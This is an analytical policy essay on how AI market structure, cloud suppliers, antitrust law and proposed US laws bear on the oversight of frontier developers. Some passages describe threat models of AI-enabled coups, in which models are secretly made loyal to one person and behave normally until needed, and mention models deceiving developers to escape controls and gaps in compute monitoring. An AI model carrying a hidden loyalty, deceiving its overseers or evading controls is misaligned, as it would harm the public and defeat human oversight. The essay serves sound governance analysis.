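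Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption during work on the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint is based on public statements by the companies. Amodei had written that coordinating the companies' pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers will have to prove an agreement, because a company can lawfully decide on its own to copy a competitor's caution.

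Most antitrust specialists seem to think that developers can do a lot together on safety without an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of specialists whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Companies can already request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert suggested that a standards organisation could handle safety issues under current law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

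Sharing test methods or accident reports is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow development. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that judges could weigh safety against competition, because of a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defence. A pact to delay new models would face the same objection.

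Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried that the uncertainty itself may deter companies from joint testing that would clearly help. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

Separation would make a voluntary agreement harder to reach, because three developers can agree more easily than eight, and a single refusal can undermine it. A law that applies to every developer avoids this problem and needs no antitrust exemption, since the government sets the limit. Amodei moved in that direction in November, when he suggested legislation with required testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Ferguson's objection would still hold if small developers couldn't afford to comply, so the expensive duties would have to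 apply only to frontier developers.

### When a refusal protects the public

A neutrality rule would require developers to treat similar customers alike, but sometimes a developer should hold a model back. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

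Ramzanali and Rajan's text excuses a developer that is obeying the law, which might cover the directive to Anthropic but probably not a request like the one to OpenAI. Their exception for fraud and malicious activity wouldn't clearly help either, because it covers customers who do harm, and nobody outside OpenAI had used the model yet. A coding start-up that wasn't a trusted partner might therefore have had a case against OpenAI for doing what the government wanted.

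A wider exception would be easy to abuse, so a better rule would judge the model separately from the customer. A developer could withhold any model, as long as its own commercial products did not use it either. If it gave the model to some customers, it would have to publish the conditions, such as security checks and records of use, and accept any company that met them, including competitors.

Emergencies need a different procedure. The developer could cut a customer off at once, but would have to explain why to an outside reviewer within, say, two weeks, and restore access if the reviewer disagreed. Embedded evaluators could serve as reviewers because they would already know the model.

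Under this rule, Anthropic would have lost the Windsurf dispute. Windsurf's users could still reach the same Claude models through other suppliers or their own accounts, so danger can't have been the reason for restricting Windsurf's access. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview would have passed if other companies could have applied on the same terms as the twelve or so partners. OpenAI's case against Cursor is harder to judge, but the reviewer might have let OpenAI refuse to supply Cursor unless SpaceX kept Cursor's data away from the people training Grok.

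Under the rule, a developer's engineers could still use a withheld model to improve their own coding tool, even if the tool itself ran on an older model. Separating models from apps would remove this advantage and make it more believable that a developer was withholding a model for safety reasons, though the developer would still have a reason to refuse access to competing model developers.

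## Who could check a developer that owns every layer?

When Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's machines, Amazon knows roughly how many chips Anthropic is using and could turn them off. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, nobody outside Google has that knowledge or control. Google's safety staff probably know far more about Gemini than Amazon knows about Claude, but they work for the executives they would have to overrule. OpenAI's safety team was in the same position when the company didn't deliver the computing power it had promised them. An outside supplier knows less, but the developer's chief executive can't dismiss it or give it orders.

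### What the owner of the machines can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies help governments supervise frontier developers. Banks already have a similar role, because they must check who their customers are, keep records and block illegal payments. Cloud companies would protect developers' models from theft, record how much computing each large customer uses, check what those customers are doing, and cut off any who break the rules. There are far fewer large cloud companies than banks, and each usually serves several developers, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with.

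A cloud company could do much of this from its billing records. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the customer gets 40% of that in practice, the total is slightly over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run to the government. The cloud company could usually tell training from answering users' questions too, because chips in a training run exchange data constantly, while users' demand rises and falls through the day.

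A cloud provider couldn't see which data the developer used or whether it had run a particular safety test, unless the developer let the provider inspect its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

Developers can also spread their work among several suppliers, as Anthropic does, so no single supplier sees everything. A regulator would have to collect and combine records from all of them.

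Outside distributors can do less. An app store, a cloud marketplace or a government department can refuse a model or demand an independent audit first, but it learns only about models the developer wants to sell.

### What became of the idea

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, and to let cloud companies check and enforce the rules as well as keep records. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department's proposed customer rule doesn't seem to have taken effect. The main bills now before Congress rely on government evaluators or independent testing organisations, not cloud companies.

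Cloud companies do watch their partners closely, as the FTC's staff found, but for their own benefit. A supplier that earns money from every sale also isn't an ideal inspector of its buyers, because it has a reason not to ask a good customer too many questions. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that allegedly reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

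### Could a few people use AI to take power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most detailed case for worrying about who controls powerful AI. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and can't do much if enough of them refuse. AI that is better than the best experts at weapons design, planning and hacking could do enough of this work that refusals would matter much less.

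Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. A leader could staff the army or the government with AI that obeys only him. Someone who builds the AI could secretly make it loyal to them, so that it behaves normally until they need it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI and use it before anyone else has something comparable.

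The argument depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. A plotter would need the AI to keep obeying him while it deceived everyone else, and developers already struggle to make their most advanced models do what they want. A coup also needs people or machines to hold buildings and arrest opponents, and armies still consist mostly of people. These are good reasons to think such a coup isn't imminent, but they would weaken as developers got better at controlling their models and armies bought more autonomous weapons.

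Most of the steps don't require a company to own several layers.

| Step | Does owning compute help? | Does owning distribution help? | Who outside could get in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train AI that beats the best experts | A little, since rented machines also work | No | The cloud company |
| Make it loyal to one person | No | No | Auditors who test for hidden loyalties |
| Keep it from everyone else | Yes, because no supplier knows about it | No | A regulator with access to unreleased models |
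| Put it into armies and ministries | No | A little, but governments can buy it directly | Buyers who use several developers |
| Persuade the public | No | Yes, especially a search engine or social network | Rival media and platforms |
| Run millions of copies | Yes, because nobody else can turn them off | No | The cloud company |

A developer that owns its compute has no outside provider that could notice misconduct or refuse service. Owning distribution matters mainly because it could help the developer persuade people. Hidden loyalties don't require owning either one, since a small developer could build them into a model on rented compute and sell it through another company.

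Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to test their models for secret loyalties and to share their strongest systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers. Separating compute, models and distribution would help with this last proposal only if it led to more good developers.

Integration matters more when people entrench power slowly and legally. A government that stores its files in a company's cloud, writes its letters in the company's office software and uses the company's model to process benefit claims would find it very hard to fine that company or risk offending its owner. If three companies supplied those services, each would have less leverage over the government.

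*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger that could arise without anyone planning it. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need their work and taxes, so people could lose influence as AI replaces workers. Splitting up AI companies wouldn't help much, because the smaller companies would replace workers too.

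### Models that nobody outside uses

Separating models from apps checks a developer only if it needs outside help to use its model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer think their companies can release the strongest models safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

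Developers can do a lot with a model they never sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof he presented of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 150-year-old problem. Unreleased models were also responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a model kept inside the company can still harm outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills, and said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

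A developer can also use its strongest model to help build the next one. This involves no app store, marketplace or customer, so an independent distributor couldn't block it. The cloud company might not notice, because thousands of copies of a model writing research code would look much like thousands answering customers, unless the developer said what they were doing.

Amodei has proposed compulsory risk assessments and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. Only someone with access inside a company could check that it had observed the pause.

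### Why a supplier might not act

Amazon could suspend Anthropic's service if it thought a model was dangerous, but Anthropic's minimum payments average about $11 billion a year, so a month's suspension would put roughly $0.9 billion at risk. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would probably fall in value too. Making Amazon sell those shares would remove only part of its financial reason not to suspend service, because AWS would still want Anthropic's payments.

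A cloud provider could also refuse a customer for the wrong reasons. SpaceX and Google both rent machines to Anthropic and compete with it, so either could cite safety when it wanted to hurt a rival. A separated cloud company would have no model of its own to protect, so its refusals would be easier to believe. Separation has this advantage even if the company seldom refuses anyone.

However, Ramzanali's bill would give this advantage mainly to developers that already have outside suppliers. Because the bill exempts in-house compute, Google and Meta still wouldn't have a supplier that could cut off their compute. Jayapal's framework seems to have no such exemption, so it could change that.

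Heim and colleagues saw this gap in 2024 and wanted the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own computing, because otherwise a developer could avoid supervision by describing its use as internal. Under their proposal, Google's data-centre staff would be legally required to keep records and could face penalties for falsifying them. But they would still be Google employees, and couldn't realistically shut Gemini down against their managers' wishes.

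### Who would check the cloud companies, or the government?

A cloud company's power to cut off a dangerous developer could also be used against a harmless one. After a separation, developers would depend on a few independent cloud companies, which would in turn depend on Nvidia and TSMC. During a shortage, the company with the scarcest machines could decide which developers grew and on what terms. Even if it had no model of its own to favour, it could favour some developers over others because of its political views, a grudge or pressure from a very large customer.

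A law that made cloud companies enforce safety rules would also strengthen the government, because officials could stop an AI project by giving an order to a few companies. That power would be very useful against a reckless developer but dangerous under a president who wanted to silence critics. Heim and colleagues think the risk of government overreach is smaller if the rules cover only a few companies doing very large projects.

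The American government is already a major user of frontier AI. In May 2026 the Department of War made agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Having eight suppliers gives some protection against a hidden loyalty in any one of them, but much less against a president or general who misuses all of them. The public can't see what happens on classified networks.

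The same problem affects government testing. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. They argued that the public must be able to oversee the government when it oversees AI.

### One project, or a few big companies

Some people think having fewer developers would be safest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would jointly support it and ban such work everywhere else. It would own everything it needed, so it would be about as integrated as an organisation can be.

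There is a reasonable case for such a project, because inspectors would have one place to visit, guards would have one set of models to protect, and no rival would be rushing to overtake it. Its members would keep it in check, since a government that distrusted its partners would have a strong reason to watch them. Separating compute, models and distribution instead relies on companies to notice and refuse things they may have no commercial reason to care about.

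An international project would also be extremely hard to set up, because every country capable of building advanced AI would have to join or accept the ban. A national project is more realistic but loses the main check. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended funding an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme was meant to get ahead of China, so it wouldn't have ended the race between countries.

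The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example of public oversight. Harry Truman, Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, learned its purpose only after Roosevelt died and he became president. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created its own committee to oversee the commission. This shows that a government can improve its oversight of a secret project later, but the United States had already used the bombs by then.

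In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar thought it was very unclear whether a single project would be better, but guessed that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. Their later argument about coups fits that guess, because heads of state are among the most likely plotters and a national project would put the strongest AI under a head of state's control.

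A milder version of the argument is that five big companies are easier to supervise than fifteen smaller ones. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one plan for testing AI, notes that there are only about five frontier developers and suggests that the government could therefore assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

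An agency's ability to check developers depends partly on how many testers it has. Suppose testing a model takes ten people six weeks, and each developer releases six models a year. Testing five developers' models would take 1,800 weeks of work, and an agency with 50 testers working 46 weeks a year could provide 2,300. If three more developers reached the frontier, the work would rise to 2,880 weeks, and the agency would have to hire more people, test less carefully or make developers wait.

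But integration is a separate issue from the number of companies. Although separating cloud computing from model development could still leave only five developers, the regulator would gain an independent source of information. It could compare Anthropic's account of a training run with Amazon's bill, whereas Google would supply both documents for its own models. A huge integrated company is also harder to punish. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a model that Google uses in its search engine and phones, because millions of people would notice within hours.

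### What public oversight would let outsiders see and stop

The nearest thing to a national system for checking AI developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls cover both training and deployment, and companies are supposed to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

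*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, sent leaders to the signing lunch but didn't sign.

In December the six companies agreed that each must form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

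These auditors will know more about models than any cloud company does, but the developers choose and pay them. Financial auditing had the same weakness. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect them, but the accord includes neither measure.

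State laws are weaker on access but legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Both laws count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls as reportable incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

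Three proposals in Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would test the models and when.

| Measure | Status | What outsiders would see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The auditor sees whether controls work | Nothing |
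| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety plans, faster incident reports | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Results from independent testers | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
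| MONITOR Act | Bill | Results from independent testers | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government evaluators inside the company see models before internal use | Internal use, release, and growth in capabilities that is too fast |

MONITOR would give the government a strong veto over releases, but a developer that used its best model only internally wouldn't need approval. That is a serious gap now that developers are discussing internal-only models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent testing before a company uses a model internally or releases it.

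The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that request. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No separation proposal would give an outsider any of these powers. The Act would apply equally to Google, Meta and Anthropic, regardless of who owned their data centres.

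The draft would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but its main weakness is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican has backed it, and the evaluators would answer to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president.

Even a regulator working inside the company would need a way to check that it had been shown everything. For Anthropic, it could ask Amazon and the other suppliers for their records. Google runs its own data centres, so the regulator could ask for their records and compare them with the electricity bills. Most data centres still buy power from a separate company, and a large training run uses so much that it is very hard to hide.
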